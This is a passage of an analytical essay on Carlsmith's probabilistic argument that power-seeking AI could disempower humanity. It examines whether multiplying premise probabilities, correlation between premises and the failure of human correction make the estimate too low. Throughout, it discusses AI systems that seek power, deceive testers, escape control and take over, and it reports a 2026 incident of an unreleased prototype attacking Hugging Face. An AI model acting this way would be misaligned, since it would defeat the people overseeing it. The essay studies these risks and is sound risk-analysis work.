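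### Merging the premises

Carlsmith tried to check for this problem with a three-premise version of his estimate, which is in his appendix and which Soares later used. He gave 65% to feasible APS systems, 35% to hard alignment and 20% to catastrophic disempowerment. If having more premises had lowered his estimate, merging them should have raised it. The three-premise version gives about 4.6%, slightly less than the 5.1% from six premises.

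The probability for the part about people also fell, from 24.7% (0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) for premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer argument to 20% for the merged premise that replaces them.

Only the 24.7% figure assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and people might be less likely to deploy dangerous systems if they had little to gain. This difference can explain only some of the drop to 20%. On Carlsmith's figures, the probability of hard alignment is 35%, and the probability of hard alignment together with strong incentives is 0.80 × 0.40, or 32%. Strong incentives are therefore present in about nine-tenths of the cases that the merged premise covers. Even if catastrophe never happened in the remaining tenth, the merged figure should be about 22.6%.

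The result is mildly reassuring at best. Carlsmith had already settled on his six numbers and got used to thinking in terms of them, and he tried to keep his answers consistent across all the versions, so their agreement is unsurprising. He did not think the exercise did much to remove possible biases.

Soares's answers moved the other way. He gave the merged premise 95%, but his answers to premises 4, 5 and 6 multiply to 90%, and his overall estimate was about 77% with three premises and 69% with six. This fits the charge, but the effect is small, and Soares expected to see it when he filled in the longer version. A proper test would randomly assign people to the three-premise or six-premise version without telling either group why.

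However, Carlsmith warns that merging premises into very few, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. A reader who is asked whether deployed systems will disempower humanity may picture a takeover and never think about the warning shots, repairs and bans that would have to fail first. For this reason, Carlsmith thought it might be valuable to expand the argument into many more premises, though he did not do so. He also points out that finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

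### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, once multiplied a series of probabilities to estimate the chance that *cryonics*, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

He said his probabilities had been conditional all along, though he had explained this in a footnote that Yudkowsky might have missed. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising stages coming true and revise one's beliefs as much as one would if they really happened, but he had tried to allow for this. For example, he thought reviving a person as a computer simulation was unlikely to prove too expensive, because a world able to do it at all would probably have very cheap computing. He gave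 physical revival, the main alternative to simulation, a probability of less than 0.1%.

Kaufman also agreed that middling answers can distort a total, and gave an example from his own work. An early version of his estimate had so many categories for miscellaneous problems that they implied a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". Someone called Jim pointed this out, and Kaufman fixed it before writing a follow-up. He denied adding stages to reach a sceptical answer, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen in advance the probability above which he would sign up.

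Kaufman defended the method itself by pointing to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a process such as buying something on a website. The business estimates the share of people who complete each step and multiplies those shares together. Kaufman said the results are imperfect but much better than guessing the overall rate. He also noted that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, and asked for more examples of both failure and success.

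Kaufman's funnel example is a good answer to the claim that multiplying is wrong in itself. The chain rule guarantees that the right conditional probabilities will give the right total, however many there are. But a business can count how many people reach each step and use next month's figures to correct an estimate that was too cautious. Someone estimating premise 5 can't make this kind of correction, so Kaufman's best example supports the method in the setting least like Carlsmith's.

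### Experiments on dividing up events

Psychologists have studied how people's estimates change when an event is divided into parts, and not all of the results support Yudkowsky. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, replacing it each time, from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, which was the worse bet because its probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. People tend to overrate a chain of likely steps when they look at it as a whole, and multiplying the steps' probabilities corrects the mistake.

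Other experiments divided an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough for it to happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked about the causes of a randomly chosen death. People put the chance of natural causes at 58% on average, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Describing the ways something can happen makes it seem more likely, which is called the *unpacking effect*.

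Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) found something similar with *fault trees*, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They asked people why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people largely forgot about them. The share people gave to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it only roughly doubled.

Carlsmith's premises could therefore raise or lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Each premise is a reminder of another way catastrophe might not happen, which may make survival seem more likely. But a list of ways correction could fail, such as missed warnings, commercial pressure, hidden copies and slow governments, would make disempowerment seem more likely.

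The experiments also don't show which answer a forecaster should trust when the right one is unknown. In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, a reader asked whether we can infer that people are wrong to become more optimistic when they see fewer ways for cryonics to fail. A longer list may remind people of real dangers they had forgotten, or make them give too much weight to trivial ones. The reader suggested adding a group whose list included spurious categories, which would help distinguish these two effects.

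### The superforecasters' totals

Good Judgment added a question about the fallacy to its survey. It asked the superforecasters whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from their direct estimate of the whole argument and, if so, in which direction.

The group's final figures do differ in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. The medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, while the median direct estimate was 1%. Some of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of the medians need not match the product of any one forecaster's answers. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 10%. Both medians are 10%, so their product is 1%, but the answers of two of the three people multiply to 9%.

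Suppose, though, that excessive caution about the human premises caused the whole gap. For the total to reach 1%, the superforecasters' answers to premises 4 and 5 would have to multiply to about 6%, but their medians multiply to 1.25%. Even with this generous adjustment, they would still be about four times as optimistic about deployment and correction as Carlsmith, whose answers multiply to 26%.

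## Hidden independence between the premises

Carlsmith states his premises conditionally, so multiplying their probabilities does not assume that the premises are independent. But he chose the 40% for premise 5 by judgement, without a model that would have forced him to account for the earlier trillion dollars of damage. Critics suspect that people in his position give the general probability that correction fails, which treats the premises as independent even though they are stated conditionally. Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises might "get treated as less correlated than they are".

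Restatements of the argument can easily drop the conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents the six premises as unconditional claims and explains the change in a footnote. This doesn't affect his own argument, which is about whether AI systems would seek power and doesn't involve multiplying probabilities. But a reader who multiplied the unconditional probabilities of the premises would get an estimate that is far too low. On Carlsmith's figures, the unconditional probability of disempowerment by this route is 5.4%, which already accounts for the probability of the earlier premises. If each premise can be true only when the earlier ones are, the six unconditional probabilities multiply to 0.0026%.

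### Causes that recur

Two events are often connected because the same thing influences both, and Carlsmith gives many of the same reasons for different premises. His reasons for doubting premise 3 include regulation, legal liability, public and economic backlash, and the threat of personal harm, all of which make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy. Regulation and market pressure are also among his reasons for thinking premise 4 might be false. He also argues that competition, harm that falls on other people, and the carelessness of some developers make both premises more likely.

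Premises 4 and 5 both require people to respond inadequately, first to warning shots and then to a much larger disaster. Many of the same governments and companies would be responsible for both responses. Carlsmith also says that monitoring and physical constraints could keep a system practically aligned, which bears on premise 3. The same monitoring could help people catch a system that had started to seek power, which bears on premise 5.

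Some shared causes are technical. A system that is good at deceiving its testers is more likely to be deployed and harder to catch afterwards. Rapid progress leaves less time for testing before release and for repairs after an accident. These causes give reason to expect the premises to be correlated, whatever one thinks about human institutions.

*What are the odds?* (2025) raises a similar problem with a model that counts four layers of protection against an AI catastrophe. If some of the layers depend on one another, losing one may mean losing another, and a world that appears to have four layers may have only two. One example the paper gives of a layer is closing borders to stop Covid. A government that was slow to close its borders might also be slow to organise testing, because the same ministers would make both decisions.

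### Two kinds of world

An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose half of all possible worlds are responsive, meaning they have competent regulators and developers who take warnings seriously, and the other half are not. In the table, "deployment failure" means premise 4 comes true, and "correction failure" means people then fail to prevent disempowerment.

| | Responsive worlds | Unresponsive worlds | Average |
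|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment failure | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Correction failure, if deployment fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both failures | 4% | 63% | 33.5% |

The averages in the first two rows are Carlsmith's figures for premises 4 and 5. Multiplying them gives 26%, but both failures happen in 33.5% of cases. If his other four figures stay the same, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.6%.

The two failures are *conditionally independent* if, once we know which kind of world we are in, learning that deployment has failed does not change the probability that correction will fail. That is true here. But we do not know which kind of world we are in, and a deployment failure is evidence that ours is unresponsive. It raises the probability of an unresponsive world from 50% to 69%, which raises the probability of a correction failure from 40% to about 51.5%. Multiplying the 65% probability of a deployment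 failure by 51.5% gives the correct probability of both failures, 33.5%.

The size of the error depends on how much the worlds differ. In this example, each kind of world is 25 percentage points from the average for deployment and 30 points from the average for correction, so the error is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 percentage points. If the worlds differed in only one of these respects, there would be no error.

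Premise 3 could share this cause, since its "superficially attractive" clause also depends on how careful people are. Suppose it is true in 30% of responsive worlds and 50% of unresponsive ones, which averages to Carlsmith's 40%. With all three premises connected this way, the total would be 8.1%.

Nobody knows how many possible worlds are responsive, or how often correction would fail in them. The error also arises only if Carlsmith's 40% is an average over all worlds, without an update on the earlier failure. Suppose instead that correction failed 53% of the time in unresponsive worlds and still 10% of the time in responsive ones. The average would then be about 32%, and updating it correctly on the earlier failure would raise it to 40%. In that case, 26% would be the right probability for both failures, and Carlsmith's total would need no adjustment.

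There is some evidence that he did update on the condition. One of his reasons for not going below 40% relies on it, since he says a world with so much damage would already be in dire trouble. His estimate also came out lower when he merged the premises, which leaves no connection between deployment and correction to overlook, than when he kept them separate, but this is only weak evidence that he had updated enough.

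Even if he ignored the condition completely, the resulting error would be limited. If correction would fail in 40% of cases on average, both failures can happen in at most 40% of cases. With his other figures, that gives a total of at most 7.9%, so hidden independence between premises 4 and 5 cannot by itself raise his estimate to anything near Kokotajlo's 65%.

### When a disaster provokes reform

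In the two-worlds example, a deployment failure only reveals what kind of world people live in. A real disaster could also change that world by setting off corrective feedback loops. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) distinguishes *positive dependence*, in which one error makes another more likely, from *negative dependence*, in which an error can make a later success more likely. For example, someone who nearly burnt down the kitchen by leaving the oven on may be especially careful the next day.

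Suppose a trillion-dollar disaster halves the chance of a correction failure in both kinds of world, to 5% in responsive worlds and 35% in unresponsive ones. Both failures then happen in 16.75% of cases, and the total falls to 3.3%. The disaster is still evidence that the world is unresponsive, but the reforms it provokes lower the chance of a correction failure by more than this evidence raises it. If the disaster reduced that chance by only about 22% in each kind of world, the two effects would cancel out, and an estimate that ignored both would happen to be correct.

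It is hard to say which effect would be larger. A society that had responded badly to smaller incidents might do so again, but a far larger disaster might persuade people whom the warning shots did not. Even then, countries might remain rivals and find it no easier to manage without the systems that caused the damage. The connection is probably positive overall, because the shared causes almost certainly exist, while an effective response is only a possibility. This conclusion is fairly weak, and we can't infer from it how far Carlsmith had already allowed for both effects.

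### Correlated forecasters

The writer who claimed in 2023 that multiplying gives systematically low answers also looked for correlations in the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers. They converted each probability *p* into log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which spreads out answers near 0% and 100%. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises, 13 had a positive correlation, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher probability to one premise tended to give a higher probability to the other. If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at least 13 being positive would be about 0.4%.

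The writer warned readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same six sets of answers. In a footnote, the writer asked whether they would have included the result if it had not supported their hypothesis. The calculation leaves out one anonymous reviewer and uses Soares's answers to the three-premise version of the argument. The writer split each of his merged answers evenly among the premises it covered, which gave him about 97% or 98% for every premise after the first and makes his answers look more uniform than they might otherwise have been.

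The pattern for the human premises is still clear among the ten named reviewers. The five who gave the highest estimates for premise 4 had a median estimate of 80% for premise 5, compared with 30% for the other five.

According to the writer, people use the same general beliefs to answer several questions. Someone who expects technology to change abruptly may think alignment will be hard and a takeover will be quick, which raises the probabilities they give premises 3 and 5. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting powerful incentives may give high probabilities to premises 2 and 4.

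However, people's answers about two events can be correlated even if the events are unconnected. Suppose we ask a hundred people how likely it is that their train will be late and that their next cake will burn. Gloomy people might give higher answers to both questions, which would make the answers correlated even though a late train doesn't make a cake more likely to burn. Events can also be connected without the answers being correlated. Suppose two trains' delays are connected, and everyone knows that the first train is late 45% of the time and that the second is late 68% of the time when the first is. Everyone will then give the same answers, so the answers won't be correlated.

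The reviewers were also estimating conditional probabilities. Kokotajlo gave 90% to premise 4 and 95% to premise 5, and he may have fully accounted for the connection between them. Other people gave lower numbers to both premises, but that does not show that he made a mistake.

The correlation matters more to a reader who does not know which reviewer to believe. Suppose the reader thinks Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are equally likely to be right. Their answers average 77.5% for premise 4 and 57.5% for premise 5, and those averages multiply to about 45%. But Aschenbrenner's two answers multiply to 13% and Kokotajlo's to about 86%, so the reader should put the chance of both failures at the average of those products, about 49%. This is the two-worlds problem again, except that the reader is unsure which reviewer is right about the world.

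### Trusting a rival after a surprise

The writer's main argument is that if a forecaster thinks premise 4 is unlikely and it comes true, this is evidence against the forecaster's view of the world and for the views of people who expected it. A forecaster who imagines this surprise should therefore give those people's opinions more weight when estimating premise 5, even without understanding why they were right.

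A sceptic who has been wrong about several premises may have good reason to defer to a rival on the next one. The writer compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft shares on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. A sensible trader would then hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four trades were unrelated. The losses suggest that the market is better at valuing companies than the trader is, even though they don't show how to value Boeing.

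Here is how this might work for someone who holds the superforecasters' median views, with 25% for premise 4 and 5% for premise 5. Suppose this person thinks there is a 10% chance that Kokotajlo is right to give them 90% and 95%. If premise 4 comes true, the chance that Kokotajlo is right becomes:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 29%

The person should then put the chance that correction fails at about 31%. Before the disaster, the same mixture of views would have given 14%. The original 5% was right only if the person's own view was correct, and a trillion dollars of damage would make that view much less plausible.

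The direction of the change depends on which rival view gains credibility. Someone who thinks people are reckless until they get badly hurt and sensible afterwards could give 90% to premise 4 and 5% to premise 5. A deployment failure would support this view as much as it supports Kokotajlo's, but trusting this view more would not raise the estimate for premise 5. None of the ten named reviewers held a view like this. Among the five most pessimistic about premise 4, the lowest answer to premise 5 was Levinstein's 50%. But ten reviewers are too few to show that the view is wrong.

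The writer supports the argument with a theorem about *logical inductors*, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner. Suppose a simple procedure generates a long list of statements. The theorem implies that if the first *n* are assumed to be true, the reasoner's confidence in the next one approaches certainty as *n* grows, even when the statements have no logical connection to one another. But the result only concerns the limit, so it doesn't establish how much to trust a rival who has been right about four premises. It also assumes that a simple procedure generates the statements, which isn't true of the claims Soares and Kokotajlo make.

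A related problem affects the general doubts that Carlsmith tried to include in his probabilities. He thinks detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he worries that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are unusually concerned about it. Both are good reasons for caution at the start. But if the first four premises came true, his picture would no longer look like a typical wrong one, and there would be less reason to apply the same doubt to premise 5. Reducing each of the six probabilities by a tenth would nearly halve their product, even if all six reductions came from the same doubt. Carlsmith says only that he included these considerations "hazily", so it is unclear whether he counted them more than once.

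### Mixing different people's answers

Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, made a much lower estimate by treating the premises as independent. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but had no 2070 deadline and separated catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI from those that people bring about deliberately. The final calculation also assumed that advanced AI would be invented.

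Bates then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, so the deployment and correction figures could come from different people. It multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to argue that we should not be surprised to see no sign of alien civilisations, even if the average estimate of their number is high.

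Just over half of the simulated totals were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The simple average was about 9.6%. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low totals pull down much further than they do a simple average. Without the random sampling, the survey's estimate was 18.7%.

Bates attributes this to low answers having a larger effect on a product than high ones. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%. Even if the sixth answer is 100%, the total stays at 1.3%, because multiplying by a probability can never increase a product. People who look only at the average answer to each premise may therefore miss how many combinations contain at least one very low number.

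The arithmetic is correct, but the random sampling also combines answers from different people. One critic imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of six premises 10% and another who gives each 99%. Their totals are one in a million and about 94%, so somebody who trusts them equally should estimate the risk at about 47%. A simulation that mixes their answers at random mostly produces combinations that neither forecaster believes, and its average total is only about 2.6% because nearly all of the combinations include at least one 10% answer.

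Bates called this the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, and had already warned in the essay that the method is very sensitive to correlation. In defence of the method, Bates pointed out that most of the correlation in the survey involved the question about how hard alignment is, and that merging some of the premises had not changed the general pattern.

Another reader suggested multiplying each person's answers separately to check whether the results were similar. When Bates did so, the simple average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%. Some people left questions blank, so the two calculations would not match exactly even without correlation. Still, the comparison suggests that mixing different people's answers removed nearly half of the average risk. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when the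 estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten.

The simple average is the right way to get a single probability. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49% faces a 25% risk, which a geometric mean would understate. So 17.3% summarizes the respondents' beliefs better than 1.6% does. Carlsmith also tried random sampling, using high and low values for his own premises. He noted that it gave a slightly narrower range than his 1% to 40% but failed to capture some correlations.

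### Second errors in nuclear power plants

Engineers who study nuclear safety also have to estimate the chance that one human error will follow another. Suppose a technician has a one in a thousand chance of setting a gauge wrongly, and a colleague who checks it has a one in a thousand chance of missing the mistake. If the errors were independent, both would happen one time in a million. But if both people use the same faulty instructions, the colleague will probably miss the mistake.

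In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a handbook, NUREG/CR-1278, that describes a way of correcting for this. The method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. An analyst first estimates *N*, the probability of the second error considered on its own. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, taking account of things like whether the same person does both tasks and how close together they are in time. Every level uses a version of the same formula:

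P(second error | first error) = N + d × (1 − N)

Here *d* is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. The table applies the formulas to a rare error, the superforecasters' 5% for premise 5, and Carlsmith's 40%.

| Dependence | Formula | N = 0.1% | N = 5% | N = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1% | 5% | 40% |
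| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 5.1% | 9.8% | 43% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 14.4% | 18.6% | 48.6% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 50.1% | 52.5% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, his total would rise to 5.5% under low dependence, 6.2% under moderate dependence, and 9.0% under high dependence. The two-worlds example, in which the chance of a correction failure rises to 51.5%, falls between moderate and high dependence.

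The figure for high dependence does not fit Carlsmith's numbers if his 40% is an average over all worlds. With a 65% chance of a deployment failure and a 70% chance that a correction failure follows, both would happen 45.5% of the time, so the average chance of a correction failure would have to be at least 45.5%. Nuclear analysts can usually ignore this problem because the first error is so rare that the chance of a second error following it barely affects the average.

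The formulas apply only if the forecasters had not already adjusted the 5% and the 40% for the earlier failure. In that case, adjusting for dependence matters much more for the optimists. Moderate dependence raises Carlsmith's 40% by about a fifth but nearly quadruples the superforecasters' 5%. With their 25% for premise 4, the chance of both failures would rise from 1.25% to about 4.6%. A very low estimate for the correction premise therefore needs particularly good evidence that the forecaster imagined a world in which the earlier safeguards had failed.

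The values of *d* are partly a matter of judgement even in nuclear engineering. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, by Yang and Park, criticises how the handbook's values were assigned. Some analysts also set a minimum for combined probabilities, in case others have assumed independence without good reason or divided a task into too many parts. Researchers can at least improve the values by watching people carry out tasks, but they can't do this for a government's response to a trillion-dollar AI disaster. The formulas also never make a second error less likely than *N*, so they can't represent a disaster that frightens people into acting.

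## Whether both human failures are required

Carlsmith's 5% covers only futures in which people deploy misaligned systems and then fail to correct them. If AI could disempower humanity after just one of these failures, the 5% would be too low even if the 65% and the 40% were right.

Correction fails in every takeover, almost by definition, because if people had stopped the systems in time, they would still have their power. This doesn't require a human mistake, since a system might act too fast for anyone to respond, and premise 5 would still be true. A takeover could more easily happen without the deployment premise being true, because a system can gain influence that nobody decided to give it.

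The two failures can also coincide. Suppose a system behaves well for years and then seizes power within a day. The takeover would do far more than a trillion dollars of damage, so premises 4 and 5 would come true at the same time. That would leave no time between them for the world to get "its act together", as Carlsmith thinks it might.

### Takeovers that the premises leave out

Carlsmith gives three examples of catastrophes that his lower bound leaves out. A misaligned APS system could gain influence by accident even if it was not attractive enough to deploy on purpose, so the catastrophe would not require premise 3. Somebody could build and deploy such systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. A system could also seek power without having all three APS properties, in which case even premise 1 might be false.

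In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith raised the possibility that alignment is easy and people get it wrong anyway. Soares replied that most of his own extra probability was on accidental deployment, and the rest was on strange and surprising violations of one condition or another.

Carlsmith deliberately leaves out disasters in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and those in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He calls the percentage point or two he adds for other routes "especially unprincipled". If that addition is about right, all six premises hold in roughly 70% to 85% of the catastrophes he includes. He also says he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

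The writer who argued in 2023 that multiplying gives low answers agreed with him that these routes add little. Five premises that can each be true or false make 32 combinations, and in theory AI could take over in any of them. But the writer thought a takeover would usually require the premises to be true. For instance, it is hard to describe a takeover by systems that nobody could afford to build. The writer made an exception for the premise that alignment is hard, because people might lose control to a large network of AI systems that were each aligned on their own. Nobody could fix such a network by finding one bad system and switching it off.

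The additional risk also appears small on a rough calculation. On Carlsmith's figures, there is a 31% chance that the first two premises are true and premise 3 is false. If accidental deployment led to a trillion dollars of damage in one in twenty of those cases, and his figures for premises 5 and 6 applied afterwards, this would add about 0.6 percentage points to his total. To add five points, and so roughly double the total, such damage would have to occur in more than 40% of those cases.

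The events of 2026 are a reason to take accidental deployment more seriously. OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the company never faced the release decision that Carlsmith analyses. Accidental deployment avoids the first human failure, but an escaped system still has to overcome whatever people do next, so the argument then depends entirely on the second failure, the failure to correct the system.

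Lifland allows for more risk from other routes than Carlsmith does. Lifland put the risk from the six premises at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%. The second estimate has a broader scope, though, and could include some of the disasters that Carlsmith deliberately excluded.

### Steps, responders and repeated emergencies

An outcome is *conjunctive* if several conditions must all hold for it to happen, and *disjunctive* if any one of several is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a conjunctive disaster can be no more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its most likely condition. The page cites Carlsmith's argument as a conjunctive example and one of Soares's as a disjunctive example. The correction premise can be either, depending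 on how a forecaster divides it.

A government trying to stop a misaligned system has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, agree on a response, carry it out and keep it up. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of success, all five succeed only 33% of the time, as in Harms's arithmetic. Failure is disjunctive, meaning that any one failed step is enough to defeat the government, so its probability is 67%.

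However, the company that built the system and the firm that owns its computers might also be able to stop it. The system would then go unstopped only if all three parties failed. If each failed 67% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would fail 30% of the time.

People may also have to succeed repeatedly. If they face ten emergencies and have a 95% chance of handling each, they have only a 60% chance of handling all ten. The 40% chance that they fail at least once happens to match Carlsmith's figure for premise 5, so someone could agree with him while thinking that people are very good at handling any particular emergency.

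| What correction requires | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One responder completes five steps, each 80% likely | 67% |
| At least one of three such responders succeeds | 30% |
| At least one of the three succeeds in each of ten emergencies | 97% |

All three results use the same 80%, so two forecasters could have the same opinion of human competence and still give very different answers to premise 5.

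The 97% is too pessimistic as an estimate of takeover, partly because humanity could fail to contain one system without permanently losing power, and partly because people may learn from each emergency. Suppose the first emergency has a 5% chance of ending in takeover, and each success halves the risk in the next one. The total risk then stays below 10% however many emergencies there are. If the risk instead doubles each time because systems become more capable, the total risk reaches 92% after five emergencies. The number of emergencies therefore matters less than whether people's ability to handle them improves faster than the systems become harder to control.

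Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive between premises but largely disjunctive within them, because many different systems or incidents could satisfy each premise. A forecaster who pictures only one laboratory and one runaway system may therefore give too low a probability.

### Many routes to disaster

Discussions of AI risk often concentrate on one story, as Sotala (2018) complained in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*. A research group builds a general AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. The full chapter, published in 2019, looks at alternatives for each part of this story, and blocking one route would not block the others. The alternatives include how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain the freedom to act, when it might turn against people, and how many AIs might be involved.

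Sotala also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a *major strategic advantage*, which is only enough to make an AI a catastrophic risk to society. The abilities needed for a catastrophe could appear in fairly specialised AI, long before superintelligence. People therefore have to control a wider range of systems, some of which might not be APS systems. But a society can recover its power after a catastrophe, so some of these catastrophes would not make premise 5 true.

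Routes can also overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage and stresses that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI that had gradually gained a great deal of power might find a way to make itself far more powerful. If each of four routes had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 40% if no two could happen together, 34% if they were independent, and 10% if they always happened together. A long list of routes is therefore weak evidence of high risk unless the routes are fairly separate.

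In one of Sotala's scenarios, AI makes up more and more of the economy, which gives people a growing incentive to hand over control. Whether this involves two human failures is debatable, because people would deploy the systems willingly and might never try and fail to correct them. Carlsmith's argument is about disempowerment that people did not intend. He thinks sharing power with AI may even turn out to be right if people choose it knowingly. A slow loss of control through many small decisions, none meant to be permanent, falls somewhere between unintended disempowerment and a knowing choice to share power.

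Soares argues that disaster is the default and that a great many things must go right to avoid it. The world must be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe. Researchers must solve alignment in time, and the organisation that builds the AI must be able to use their solution. Governments must not get in the way, researchers must see every lethal problem far enough ahead, managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody may leak the technology. On this view, one human failure in the wrong place could be enough to cause disaster. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

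Soares's list has sixteen main conditions. If humanity had a 90% chance of meeting each one and they were independent, it would have about a 19% chance of meeting them all. If they were always met or missed together, that chance would be 90%. Soares accepts that they are strongly correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He therefore thinks humanity's chances are at least as good as the chance that he is wrong about its general competence. He also accepts that success in one area can make up for failure in another, as when an excellent technical solution makes good teamwork less important.

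Given these concessions, his pessimism comes mostly from his low opinion of how competently people will act, rather than from the length of the list. He cites the American government's response to Covid, which included a ban on private testing. This is a reasonable example of institutional failure, but weak evidence of how governments would respond after seeing AI cause a disaster.

One reader of Soares's argument objected that he treats it as almost certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Another pointed out that he leaves out warning shots followed by a huge effort to avert disaster. Both described ways correction could save people who had failed to meet his conditions. A 50% chance of such a correction succeeding would reduce a 90% risk to 45%. Soares thinks the chance is far smaller, for the reasons he gave when answering premise 5. His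 disjunctive argument therefore relies on the same disputed estimate of correction as Carlsmith's conjunctive one.

### Reaching a safe state

Lifland's criticism is about what counts as success. He thinks forecasters should approach AI the way players of strategy board games often approach a game, by thinking about *win conditions*, which are positions from which they feel confident of winning. Ultimately, humanity has to reach a state where there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned system that ruins everything. An intermediate goal might be a world where the main developers have agreed to slow down, safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and researchers make rapid progress on alignment.

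He gives two reasons why asking instead about catastrophe leads to low estimates. People tend to consider whether a particular system or group of systems will disempower humanity, and forget how many developers there may be. They are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, though such probabilities may be justified if it is hard to stop new developers from building misaligned systems.

Carlsmith replied that an estimate of whether humanity reaches a nearly ideal future would have to include many things outside his report, such as the misuse of aligned AI and futures that are merely disappointing. But he agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody will deploy systems that disempower humanity, and said his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable.

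The criticism is especially relevant to correction, because avoiding a takeover until 2070 is much easier than making the world permanently safe. Suppose APS systems arrive in 2050 and the yearly risk of takeover is 1% from then on. The risk is about 18% by 2070, but about 87% over 200 years. Carlsmith's question covers only the period to 2070, so a forecaster could correctly give a low answer and still expect a takeover eventually. The answer wouldn't be biased, but it may be low only because the takeover would come after 2070.

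### Barriers that could each save humanity

Three philosophers start from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might escape destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
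- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction requires all four barriers to fail. Cappelen and colleagues call this a *Swiss cheese* model, because harm gets through only if there is a hole in every slice. As in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, each probability assumes that the earlier barriers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues give several imaginary people's estimates to show how widely the results can vary.

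| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

They also imagine someone who gives each barrier a 5% to 25% chance, and report a probability of destruction of about 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

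Although the list is about survival, the model has the same structure as Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe follows a series of failures. Soares's list has the opposite structure, since he thinks many things must go right, while the philosophers think one is enough. Two of the philosophers' barriers, bans and oversight, depend mainly on human conduct. The moderate optimist gives a 25% chance that both fail, close to the 26% obtained by multiplying Carlsmith's human premises. The cultural plateau fan gives 63%, despite having more faith in bans than in any other barrier. The comparison with Carlsmith is loose because the philosophers have no separate barrier for a developer's decision not to release a system.

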